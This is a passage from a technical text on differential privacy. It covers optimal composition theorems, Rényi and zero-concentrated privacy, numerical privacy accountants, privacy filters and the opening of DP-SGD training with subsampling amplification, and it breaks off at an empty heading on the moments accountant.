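Suppose k mechanisms each satisfy (ε, δ). In the form that Murtagh and Vadhan give, the smallest correct total delta at a total epsilon of ε′ is

1 − (1 − δ)^k × (1 − D),

where D is the sum, over every number j of true answers for which the term is positive, of

C(k, j) × (e^(jε) − e^(ε′) × e^((k − j)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k,

and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of k. The factor (1 − δ)^k is the probability that none of the k mechanisms leaks the truth outright. If none does, j true answers and k − j false ones give a privacy loss of (2j − k)ε, and D is the usual formula for delta applied to that loss.

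The bound is easy to check by hand for two coin-toss surveys of the same person. Both answers are true with probability 9/16, which gives a loss of 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. Every other outcome has a loss of zero or less, so at a total epsilon of 2, delta is 9/16 × (1 − e²/9), or about 10%. The largest loss is so common that setting epsilon even slightly below the basic total makes delta unacceptably large.

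With 100 counts at an epsilon of 0.1 each, the largest loss is extremely rare. On average, about 52.5 of the 100 randomised answers are true, and a loss above 4.8 requires at least 75 true answers. This happens about three times in a million, and the formula gives a delta of 8.1 × 10^−7 at a total epsilon of 4.8. At a delta of 10^−6, the total epsilon is 4.77. If each count also has its own delta of 10^−6, the total epsilon is unchanged and the total delta rises to about 0.0001.

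| Number of counts | Basic total | Advanced total (2010 theorem) | Optimal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.31 | 4.77 |
| 400 | 40 | 14.72 | 10.92 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.14 | 19.34 |

The totals in the last two columns are for a delta of 10^−6. For 100 or more counts, the optimum is 24% to 29% below the advanced total. Murtagh and Vadhan found reductions of 30% to 40% in their comparisons.

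Kairouz and colleagues also give a simpler formula, which in this example reduces to

k × ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)).

Its first term is exactly the average loss of k randomised responses. For the 100 counts, the whole formula gives 5.76, practically the same as Steinke's version. Part of the gap to 4.77 arises because the formula uses a general inequality for the tail of a sum. Using the exact probabilities instead reduces the total to 5.2. The rest arises because delta's exact definition counts only part of the probability of a loss just above epsilon.

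Any single pair of epsilon and delta overstates the risk. An epsilon of 4.77 with a delta of 10^−6 would allow an attacker who starts from even odds to guess right 99.2% of the time. The theorem's full curve lowers that limit to about 69%, which the best attack achieves against 100 counts with geometric noise.

Kairouz and colleagues stated their theorem for a grid of totals, here 10, 9.8, 9.6 and so on. The smallest valid total on that grid is 4.8. *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy* (Chourasia, Javaid and Sikdar, 2025) contains a formula that is exact for every epsilon. Chourasia and colleagues presented it as an improvement on the earlier theorem, but it improves on it only between the grid values. Their formula rearranges the one Murtagh and Vadhan had already given, so it also yields 4.77.

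Chourasia and colleagues' method is new, however, and handles more than a single (epsilon, delta) pair per mechanism. It takes the Laplace transform of each mechanism's privacy profile. When two mechanisms are composed, these transforms multiply, apart from a known factor. This gives the exact combined profile from any two profiles, even if the analyst chooses the second mechanism after seeing the first output. Applying the method to the profile of randomised response gives the optimal composition theorem.

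### Unequal parameters

When all the epsilons are equal, only the number of true answers matters, so 100 mechanisms give 101 cases. When the epsilons differ, it also matters which answers are true. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that the optimal total is still the total for the matching randomised responses, but the formula has a term for every subset of the mechanisms, which means about 10^30 terms for 100 different epsilons.

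They also proved that computing the exact value is #P-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal products. #P is the class of problems of counting such solutions. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and very few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

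In the proof, each epsilon is the logarithm of a root of one of the numbers in the list, so adding epsilons corresponds to multiplying numbers. The curve of total delta against total epsilon has a kink at every loss that some subset of true answers produces, and the size of the kink depends on how many subsets produce that loss. Anyone who could compute the curve exactly could therefore count the ways to divide the list into two groups with equal products. The problem stays hard even if every delta is zero and the epsilons add up to a tiny total.

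In practice this hardness matters little, because Murtagh and Vadhan also found a fast algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the user wants. It adapts a method for counting the solutions of knapsack problems, which are sets of items that fit within a weight limit. Its answer is never below the optimum. If the user asks for an accuracy of 0.01, the answer is at most 0.01 above the optimum for a delta about 0.5% smaller. For 100 mechanisms with an average epsilon of 0.1, it takes roughly a hundred million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

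The optimal total is easy to compute exactly when the releases have only a few different epsilons. If an office publishes the 100 counts and one more release at an epsilon of 1, Steinke's formula gives a total of 8.4, but the optimum is 5.72. That is the 4.77 for the counts alone plus slightly less than the extra release's own epsilon. Most of the apparent penalty for mixing one high-epsilon release with many low-epsilon ones came from the formula's reliance on the sum of squares.

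### Several guarantees for the same mechanism

A data holder may know more than one pair of epsilon and delta values for each mechanism without knowing its whole privacy profile. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026) solved this case exactly in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*. One of their examples is a mechanism that satisfies differential privacy both with epsilon 0.3 and delta 0 and with epsilon 0.15 and delta 0.02.

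The worst mechanism with both guarantees picks one of two randomised responses at random and reveals to the attacker which one it picked. In the example, it uses an epsilon of 0.15 three quarters of the time and 0.3 otherwise. When 20 such mechanisms run on the same data, the number that use 0.3 is random, so the combined mechanism is a weighted mixture of compositions with unequal epsilons.

A simple alternative is to compute one total from each pair and keep the better one at each point. Cadir and colleagues found that this and a more refined earlier bound are close to the exact answer for three mechanisms but become much worse as the number grows. Each total ignores the other pair. With only the first pair, the auditor has to assume an average loss of 0.045 per mechanism, although the worst mechanism that satisfies both pairs has an average loss of 0.020. With only the second, the auditor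 has to allow for a 2% leak each time, which adds up to a delta of 33% over 20 mechanisms.

The method extends to any number of (ε, δ) pairs. A full trade-off curve is equivalent to a possibly infinite list of such pairs, so adding pairs moves the bound from the worst case for a given guarantee towards the mechanism's true total privacy loss.

### Whether the square root can be avoided

The optimal total epsilon still grows roughly with the square root of the number of counts, from 4.77 for 100 counts to 10.92 for 400. This growth is unavoidable when independent mechanisms each use their full epsilon, but an office could answer all the questions jointly with one mechanism, and composition theorems don't limit such a mechanism.

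Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved a limit that also applies when a mechanism computes its answers jointly. In their setting, an office wants to publish the share of n people who have each of d yes-or-no attributes, with an error of at most a third. Even at this low accuracy, any mechanism with approximate differential privacy needs n to be at least about √d, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time. Independent noise with advanced composition already achieves this, so a better method can gain very little. Ignoring constants and logarithms, data from 1,000 people is enough to publish the shares for about a million attributes.

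The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to trace pirated copies. A film distributor hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy. Pirates may combine their copies to disguise the source, but wherever all their copies have the same bit, the combined copy must have it too. A good code lets the distributor identify at least one pirate from the combined copy and almost never accuses an innocent customer.

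Now let each person's record be one customer's string. If the database holds three pirates with the strings 1011, 1101 and 1001, the shares of 1s in the four positions are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. If the office publishes each share with an error below a third, anyone can round the published shares to 0 or 1, and the first and last will round to 1. The rounded string then obeys the rule for a pirated copy, so the distributor's tracing method will name someone in the database.

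This contradicts differential privacy. With n people in the database, the tracing method names some particular person with probability at least about 1/n. If the office removes that person's record, the output distribution barely changes, so the method still names them with probability at least about (1/n − δ)/e^ε. But they are now innocent, and with a good code the method would accuse an innocent person far less often. The argument needs a delta well below 1/n, which any meaningful guarantee has. Gábor Tardos had constructed codes for n customers with length about n², so a private mechanism can answer accurately only if d, the number of attributes, is below roughly n².

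Reconstruction attacks recover most of a database from accurate answers. The tracing argument identifies only one participant, but it works even when the answers are off by nearly a third of the population.

The limit concerns the number of attributes in each record rather than the number of questions. With independent noise, the number of people needed grows with the square root of the number of questions. Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum's method answers all the questions from one approximation of the data, which it gradually improves. The number of people it needs grows with √d times the logarithm of the number of questions, where d is the number of attributes. For a million questions about records with 100 attributes, these factors are 1,000 for independent noise and about 140 for Hardt and Rothblum's method, ignoring constants. Bun and colleagues proved that the method's factor is nearly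 optimal for large sets of questions chosen to be hard. The method is less attractive when answers must be very accurate, because halving the error quadruples the number of people it needs but only doubles the number needed with independent noise.

Pure differential privacy requires more people. Even for the d shares, it needs about d people instead of √d. For large sets of questions, Fitzsimons (2026) proved in *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* that a number of people proportional to d times the logarithm of the number of questions is enough, which matches the known lower limit for records with many attributes. The error now shrinks with the square root of the number of people, rather than the cube root as under earlier general methods.

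Fitzsimons's mechanism may take exponentially long to run, and the constant in its guarantee is about 350. For the million questions about 100 attributes, at an epsilon of 1, the guarantee is better than answering zero to everything only if the data covers more than about 125 million people. The result settles how the error grows, but an office couldn't use the mechanism.

Fitzsimons also describes a newer fingerprinting result by Xin Lyu and Kunal Talwar, which replaces √d in the limit with √(d × ln(1/δ)). The number of people needed therefore rises as delta shrinks, and at a delta of about 2^−d it reaches the number needed for pure differential privacy.

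## Tighter totals from knowing the noise

The optimal composition theorem uses only each mechanism's epsilon and delta, but an office that publishes its own statistics also knows what noise it added. Suppose it publishes the number of residents with each of 100 medical conditions, adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. One person could have all 100 conditions and so change every count by 1. The office wants to state its total epsilon at a delta of 10^−5.

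| Method | Total epsilon | Noise per count needed for a total epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 57 | 572 |
| Advanced composition (Steinke's version) | 46 | 294 |
| Zero-concentrated differential privacy | 5.3 | 49 |
| Exact calculation | 4.4 | 37 |

The four totals in the middle column differ only in how they are calculated. The noise, and therefore the risk to residents, is the same for all of them. If the office had to keep its total epsilon at 1 and relied on basic composition, it would add 15 times as much noise as it needs.

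### What one pair per count leaves out

For basic composition, the office divides delta equally among the 100 counts, so each gets 10^−7. The standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism then gives each count an epsilon of √(2 ln(1.25/10^−7))/10 = 0.572, and these epsilons add up to 57.

For advanced composition, the office can keep half of delta for δ′ and divide the other half among the counts, which gives each a delta of 5 × 10^−8 and an epsilon of 0.584. In Steinke's formula, the average loss then contributes 100 × 0.584²/2 = 17.0 and the variation contributes 0.584 × √(200 ln(1/δ′)) = 28.8, for a total epsilon of 46. The 2010 formula gives 75, which is worse than basic composition.

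Some of this excess comes from the standard formula for a single count. Balle and Wang's exact condition lowers the two totals to about 45 and 33. These are still far too high, mainly because a composition theorem has to allow for the worst mechanism with the given pair, which is a randomised response whose loss is always 0.584 or −0.584, apart from rare leaks. The actual loss from one count is normally distributed with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 0.584 is almost six standard deviations above that mean, but losses of that size are routine for the randomised response. Its average loss is 0.166, or 33 times the true average.

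### Rényi differential privacy

A better summary of the loss would keep track of how often large values occur. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed an average that gives extra weight to large losses. It uses a measure of the distance between two distributions that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence between a mechanism's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets is

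D_α = ln(E[e^((α − 1)L)]) / (α − 1),

where L is the privacy loss and E is the average over the random output. A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order α with the bound ε(α) if D_α is at most ε(α) for every pair of neighbours.

The order α determines how much weight large losses get. D_α approaches the average loss as α approaches 1 and the largest possible loss as α grows without limit, so a bound at infinite order is pure differential privacy. For randomised response with a 3/4 chance of a true answer, the average loss is 0.55, the divergence at order 2 is ln(3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 0.85, and the largest loss is 1.10.

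Rényi bounds of the same order add up under composition. The total loss L is the sum of the mechanisms' losses, so e^((α − 1)L) is a product with one factor for each mechanism. With independent noise, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and taking the logarithm turns this into a sum. If an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, the second average stays within its bound for every possible first answer, so the sum of the bounds still holds.

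For Gaussian noise, the loss is normal with mean m = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2m. The average of e^(tL) for such a variable is e^(tm + t²m). Setting t = α − 1, taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives the Rényi divergence D_α = αm, which is α/200 for one of the office's counts and α/2 for all 100 together.

To convert a Rényi bound into an epsilon and a delta, Mironov uses

ε = ε(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

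This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. By this inequality, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^((α − 1)(ε(α) − ε)). Setting this equal to δ, as in the proof of advanced composition, and solving for ε gives the formula. The formula is valid at every order, so the office can try several and report the smallest result.

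| Order | Rényi bound for 100 counts | Added by the conversion | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |

The best order gives a total epsilon of 5.3 for the 100 counts, although the exact answer is 4.4. Part of the difference comes from Markov's inequality. An output with a loss just above epsilon adds almost nothing to delta, but the inequality counts it in full. It also counts outputs with a loss below epsilon, which add nothing. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) uses tighter conversions that two groups published in 2020, one led by Borja Balle and the other by Clément Canonne. These shrink the exponential curve in Markov's inequality until it just covers what each output adds to delta. At order 5.4 this reduces delta by a factor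 of 13, and the total epsilon falls to 4.73.

The rest of the gap remains because many distributions have the same Rényi divergence at a given order, and the conversion has to hold for the worst of them. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, contrasts this with the privacy profile, which gives the exact delta for each epsilon.

The loss in conversion can outweigh the benefit of knowing the noise. For the earlier example of 100 counts with Laplace noise, each at an epsilon of 0.1, Mironov's formula for Laplace noise and his conversion give a total epsilon of about 5.5 at a delta of 10^−6. The optimal composition theorem gives 4.77 using only the epsilons.

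On the other hand, a Rényi bound rules out some failures that a single pair of epsilon and delta allows. An output with infinite loss, such as the ultramarine row in the colour survey, makes the Rényi divergence infinite at every order above 1, so a mechanism with a finite Rényi bound cannot produce one.

### The zero-concentrated form

A Rényi guarantee consists of one number for every order. Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke condensed it into a single number, rho (ρ), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), building on an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum. A mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ if its Rényi divergence is at most ρα at every order α above 1. On a graph of divergence against order, the mechanism's curve must stay on or below the line through the origin with slope ρ.

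Gaussian noise produces exactly such a line, with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Rho adds up under composition because the Rényi bounds do. Each of the office's counts has a ρ of 0.005, so the total is 0.5. Choosing the best order in Mironov's conversion gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which is 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 11.51) = 5.3, the same as the best row of the table.

Steinke's version of advanced composition also follows from this definition. Bun and Steinke proved that any mechanism with a pure epsilon has a ρ of at most ε²/2. Mironov's simpler proof gives a bound four times as large. For k such mechanisms, the total ρ is at most kε²/2, and the conversion then gives a total epsilon of kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

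The drawback is that the straight line has to hold at all orders. Some useful mechanisms have a low divergence at moderate orders and a much higher one at large orders, so any line that covers the whole curve is far too high at the moderate orders that matter. Mironov's definition applies to one order at a time, so an accountant can get more accurate results by storing the bound at a few dozen orders, adding up the losses at each order separately and converting at the end.

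### Adding the squares of mu

For Gaussian noise, the total privacy loss can be computed exactly. A count with noise of standard deviation σ has a μ of 1/σ, and its loss is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². When independent normal variables are summed, the result is normal and the means and variances add, so the total loss is that of a single Gaussian mechanism whose μ² is the sum of the individual μ². In the example, each of the 100 counts has a μ of 0.1, so the total μ² is 100 × 0.1² = 1 and the total μ is 1.

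The neighbour's attack shows why this is the right answer. If the person has all 100 conditions, the neighbour can average the 100 published counts. The average has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it moves by 1 when the person joins or leaves the data. The whole release therefore reveals as much as one count with a noise of 1. Balle and Wang's condition for that count is

Φ(1/2 − ε) − e^ε × Φ(−1/2 − ε) ≤ δ.

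At an epsilon of 4.38, the left-hand side is 5.22 × 10^−5 − 79.8 × 5.30 × 10^−7, which is about 9.9 × 10^−6, just below the target.

In *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) proved that, as the number of published values grows, no noise with the same mean squared error as Gaussian noise reaches a smaller delta in the limit. The result holds when the target delta is below a threshold. For an epsilon of 1, that threshold is at least 0.65, so the result covers every delta used in practice. For releases of only a few values, they found noise distributions with up to 15% less error than the Gaussian.

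The squares of μ also add for mechanisms with other kinds of noise, but the result may be only an upper limit. The central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues shows that when many mechanisms each reveal little, the trade-off curve of the whole sequence approaches a Gaussian one. To find the μ of that curve, one takes the average total loss (the evidence for the true dataset) under each of the two datasets, adds the two averages, and divides by the standard deviation of the total loss. For 100 randomised responses with an epsilon of 0.1 each, both averages are 0.50 and the standard deviation is 1.00, so μ is about 1. This approximation gives an epsilon of 4.89 at a delta of 10^−6, close to the exact 4.77.

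Here the approximation errs on the safe side, but it doesn't always. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) found in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* that it can give an epsilon well below the true one for DP-SGD. In their example, each training step used a random 0.1% of the data, and delta was 10^−7. A normal approximation may be accurate to within a percentage point for most purposes but wrong by a large factor about events that happen once in ten million runs.

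The theorem also has no error bound for a given number of steps, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Edgeworth Accountant*. They add correction terms to the normal approximation, for example for the skew of the loss, and prove upper and lower bounds on the true delta. For identical mechanisms, their method's running time doesn't grow with the number of steps. Sarwate and colleagues describe another refinement, the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the loss distribution before applying the normal approximation.

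### How a numerical accountant works

A program can also compute the distribution of the total loss directly, for any type of noise. Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi introduced this approach in 2018, and in 2020 Antti Koskela and colleagues made it much faster with the fast Fourier transform.

The accountant first needs a worst-case pair of distributions for each mechanism, called a dominating pair. At every epsilon, this pair must require a delta at least as large as any two neighbouring datasets do. For a count with Gaussian noise, the pair is two normal distributions with means 1 apart. If the data holder knows only a mechanism's epsilon and delta, the pair comes from the randomised response with occasional leaks. Bok gives the rule for combining these pairs. If each step has a dominating pair, independent draws from all of them dominate the whole sequence, even if the analyst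 chooses each question after seeing earlier answers.

Sometimes no real pair of neighbours is the worst at every epsilon, so the accountant has to construct an artificial pair that is worse than any real one. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case at only one order, and Bok shows that this sometimes gives it a lower total in model training.

Next the accountant replaces the continuous loss with a finite list of values. In the example, the loss of one count is normal with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1. The accountant might use a grid of multiples of 0.01 and move the probability between grid points onto them. The grid also has to end somewhere, and the accountant can safely cut it off by adding the probability of any loss beyond the upper end to delta.

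The rounding must never make the mechanism look more private than it is. The simplest safe method rounds every loss up. This adds 0.005 to each loss on average, or 0.5 over 100 counts, which raises the reported epsilon from 4.38 to about 4.88. A grid 100 times finer reduces the total excess to 0.005, but the computation takes correspondingly longer.

A method by Vadym Doroshenko and colleagues instead splits the probability at each value between the grid points on either side, in shares that keep the average of the likelihood ratio e^L under the neighbouring dataset unchanged. Delta is the average of max(0, e^L − e^ε) under that dataset. As a function of e^L, this is flat and then rises in a straight line, so spreading probability to both sides without changing the average of e^L can raise delta but never lower it. In the example, this method adds less than 0.01 to epsilon even with the coarse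 grid. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) proves for a related calculation that this splitting reduces the error in the average loss from roughly the size of the grid spacing to roughly its square.

The accountant then computes the distribution of the total loss. For two counts, the probability of a given total is a sum over all pairs of grid points with that total, an operation called convolution. With 50,000 grid points, doing this for every total takes 2.5 billion multiplications. The fast Fourier transform rewrites a distribution as a combination of waves, which reduces convolution to one multiplication per wave. For 100 identical counts, the accountant transforms the distribution once, raises each of the 50,000 numbers to the 100th power and transforms the result back. This method treats the grid as a circle, so a total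 beyond the upper end reappears as a large negative loss, which would hide a serious leak. The grid must be wide enough that such totals are extremely rare.

Finally, the accountant computes delta for any given epsilon by averaging max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) over the distribution of the total loss L. Repeating this for many epsilons produces the whole privacy profile without another convolution.

*A Randomized Approach for Tight Privacy Accounting* (2023) instead simulates the total loss many times and averages the same quantity. In the example, the loss exceeds 4.38 in only about one of every 19,000 simulated releases, and the rest contribute nothing to the estimate. Feldman and Shenfeld consider the amount of computation needed at a small delta the method's main weakness.

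### Certified error and running time

Gopi and colleagues made the rounding errors cancel. They shift the grid slightly so that the rounded loss has the same average as the true one. Some errors are then positive and others negative, and over k steps they typically add up to about √k times the grid spacing instead of k times. If δ̃ is the computed privacy profile, the true profile satisfies

δ̃(ε + a) − b ≤ δ(ε) ≤ δ̃(ε − a) + b,

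where the user chooses the error limits a and b in advance. For the 100 counts, an error of 0.01 in epsilon and 10^−8 in delta requires a spacing of about 0.0003 and roughly 52,000 grid points.

The office can publish the upper bound as its guarantee. A more precise calculation could lower it by at most about 0.02, the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The lower bound is calculated for the chosen pair of distributions, so it doesn't apply to the real mechanism if no neighbouring datasets are as bad as that pair. Gopi and colleagues tested their program on Gaussian noise without sampling, which has an exact formula, and the true curve lay between the two bounds. The program doesn't accept a delta below 10^−10 because ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable at that scale.

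Greater accuracy generally takes more computing time. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a Fourier accountant for data that a trusted party has shuffled. This accountant too returns certified lower and upper bounds, and halving the gap between them roughly doubles its running time.

For k repetitions of one mechanism, the running time of Koskela and Honkela's method grows as k^1.5, and the running time of Gopi and colleagues' method grows as √k. In tests by Gopi and colleagues, the available implementation of Koskela and Honkela's method became unstable beyond 2,000 steps, while training a large model can take hundreds of thousands. *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrow, fine grid for the first part of the sum and a wide, coarse one for the rest. With two such stages, the time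 grows as the fourth root of k, and with more stages it grows more slowly still. The measured gain at 65,536 steps was modest, with the two-stage version running 2.66 times as fast as Gopi and colleagues' program for Gaussian noise with random sampling and 2.3 times as fast for Laplace noise.

Feldman and Shenfeld report a much larger gain for training schemes that use each person's data in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. In one setting with more than ten thousand training updates, the earlier accountant typically took over an hour on one core of an Apple M4 chip to get the final epsilon within 0.05. Their algorithm computes the loss distribution for the random choice of steps in 0.012 seconds. With the same noise, it also lowers the bound on epsilon from 0.985 to 0.92 at a delta of 10^−6. Speed matters because an engineer has to run the accountant repeatedly to find the amount of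 noise that gives the desired epsilon.

### Budgets chosen while the analysis runs

So far, the analyst could choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the privacy loss allowed for each question was fixed in advance. Real analysts may want to choose that too, for example by asking a very noisy question first and allowing more loss on a follow-up if the answer looks interesting. Ryan Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this in 2016. A privacy filter receives a fixed privacy budget and stops the analysis before a question would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports a running upper bound on the loss so far, which must remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

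The simplest filters let an analyst choose privacy parameters along the way without loosening the bound on the total loss. Rogers and colleagues proved that an analyst with a pure epsilon budget can keep choosing new epsilons as long as their sum stays within it. The same holds for Rényi bounds at a fixed order and, as Koskela and colleagues showed in 2023, for the squares of μ. Suppose the office has a total μ of 1 and has published 50 counts with noise of 10, which uses half of the squared budget. After seeing those results, it can decide whether to use the rest for 50 more counts like these, 200 counts with noise of 20, or a single count with noise of 1.41.

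Budgets in epsilon and delta are harder to handle. Justin Whitehouse and colleagues built a filter for them in 2023 by converting each guarantee to an approximate form of zero-concentrated differential privacy. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, report that this filter loses essentially nothing compared with advanced composition. Regehr and colleagues say that its constants are worse than those of the best composition with fixed parameters, because the conversion is lossy.

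Running a numerical accountant on the questions actually asked and stopping when the exact total reaches the budget would be better, but this natural filter is not valid in general, as Tran and colleagues and Regehr and colleagues independently proved in 2026. It can fail in two steps. Suppose a neighbour starts with even odds on whether the five-year-old was referred, and the office publishes the random rating of "high", "medium" or "low" described earlier. Each rating is equally likely, and the neighbour is 75% sure after "high" or "low" and still at 50% after "medium". The next release is either a randomised response that is true two thirds of the time, or a mechanism that reveals the truth with probability 1/4 and otherwise prints nothing.

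| Second release | Correct guesses after "medium" | After "high" or "low" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the randomised response | 66.7% | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Always the possible leak | 62.5% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Whichever suits the rating | 66.7% | 81.3% | 76.4% |

Suppose the budget is the smallest one that covers both fixed plans, so that an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 75% of the time. The accountant calculates that the rating plus either second release is within the budget. But if the analyst chooses the second release based on the rating, the attacker can be right 76.4% of the time. Neither second release is worse for privacy in every situation, so choosing between them based on the rating can leak more than either fixed plan, and checking a single path can't detect this.

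Both groups found that the filter is safe when this can't happen. Two mechanisms are comparable if their trade-off curves don't cross. Apart from technical conditions, the natural filter is valid for every budget exactly when all the mechanisms the analyst may use, and all their combinations, are comparable. Gaussian guarantees meet this condition, because a smaller μ is always better and combining them gives another Gaussian guarantee. Mechanisms with an epsilon of zero and some delta also meet it. Mechanisms with pure differential privacy do not, because the curves of different combinations can cross. Adding their epsilons is still valid, and the problem affects only attempts to improve on that sum with exact accounting. The Gaussian mechanism on random samples of the data, which DP-SGD uses, also fails the condition.

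Regehr and colleagues also bounded how much the guarantee weakens under the natural filter. If the two neighbouring datasets are equally hard to tell apart in both directions, as they are for many common mechanisms, an analysis of up to k questions still satisfies a guarantee with epsilon and delta larger by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with k. They don't know whether the logarithm is necessary. The result gives only a rate of growth, so an office can't use it to calculate its own epsilon.

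They also propose a filter that is always valid. After each question, it sets a new remaining budget that, combined with that question's privacy loss, doesn't exceed the old one, so the whole analysis stays within the original budget. With a Gaussian budget, the new filter finds the largest remaining μ that meets this condition, whereas the older one first converts each question to its own μ. For a question with a pure epsilon of 0.1, the older filter deducts 0.0157 from μ², and the new one deducts about 0.01 on average when the budget is large. The new filter therefore allows about 57% more such questions, asymptotically as many as the analyst could ask with all the epsilons fixed in advance.

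For sampled Gaussian noise, Tran and colleagues extended the central limit theorem to privacy budgets chosen as the analysis proceeds, and used it to build an approximate filter. The filter becomes accurate when each step samples almost none or almost all of the data. They simulated ten billion runs at a 10% sampling rate and found that the filter understated the privacy loss, so it gives no safe guarantee at that rate.

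A filter could also use the published answers. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, compare procedures that use only the plan of the analysis, those that also use which mechanisms ran, and those that use the outputs as well. They constructed analyses in which each extra level of information lets a filter allow arbitrarily many more releases under the same guarantee. For odometers, extra information can keep the error bounded when it would otherwise grow with the length of the analysis. They designed these extreme cases to show the gap, and using the outputs is risky because when the filter stops can reveal information. Their earlier work showed that some seemingly natural rules, which stop according to the actual privacy loss so far, do not preserve differential privacy.

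## Training models with differential privacy

Training a neural network takes thousands of steps, and each step computes something new from the training data, so a privacy guarantee for the finished model has to cover a long series of releases. The standard method for private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the model's error on that example. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in that direction. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

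1. Choose a batch by including each example with a small probability p, independently of the others.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, update the weights and start again.

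Like the cap on incomes, clipping is needed because one example could otherwise change the sum by any amount. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Adding or removing an example then changes the sum by at most C, so a step that uses the example has a μ of 1/σ, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The program computes the new weights from the noisy sum alone, so a guarantee for all the noisy sums also covers the final model and any use of it. The limit of C on this change no longer holds if an example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, as it does with batch normalisation, a common training technique.

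The noise is the same size whether the batch has 100 examples or 10,000. If the clipping limit and the noise multiplier are both 1, the noise in each entry of the summed gradient has a standard deviation of 1. If the clipped gradients average 0.01 in some entry, 100 examples add up to 1, which the noise can easily hide. With 10,000 examples the total is 100, and the noise hardly matters. Private training therefore needs much larger batches than ordinary training.

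### What random batches add

An example that isn't in a batch has no effect on that training step. If outsiders can't tell which examples were chosen, everyone has some protection before the program adds any noise. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes this as plausible deniability about whether a person's data was used in the computation.

Suppose a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the examples in its batch, and Alice's example joins the batch with probability p. Let A be the probability that the output falls in some set if she is in the batch, and B the probability if she is not. With her example in the dataset, the overall probability is (1 − p)B + pA. Without it, the probability is B. Since A is at most e^ε × B + δ, the first probability is at most

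(1 − p + p × e^ε) × B + pδ.

The step is therefore differentially private with an epsilon of ln(1 − p + p × e^ε) for the whole dataset, a formula that *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) also gives. Comparing the two datasets in the opposite order gives no larger epsilon. Researchers call this reduction in epsilon amplification by subsampling.

| Epsilon for examples in the batch | Epsilon for the dataset at a 1% sampling rate |
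|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3.4 |

Sampling 1% of the data divides the privacy loss by about 100 when epsilon is small, but only subtracts about 4.6 when epsilon is large, which is ln(1/p) for a sampling rate p of 0.01.

Random sampling still lowers the total epsilon after composition. In 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1%, each example is used about 100 times. If each step has an epsilon of 1 before sampling is taken into account, sampling reduces it to 0.017, and Steinke's formula gives a total of 10.4 at a delta of 10^−6. If the attacker knew which batches held Alice's example, her privacy loss would come from about 100 steps with an epsilon of 1 each, and the formula would give nothing better than their sum, 100.

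### The moments accountant

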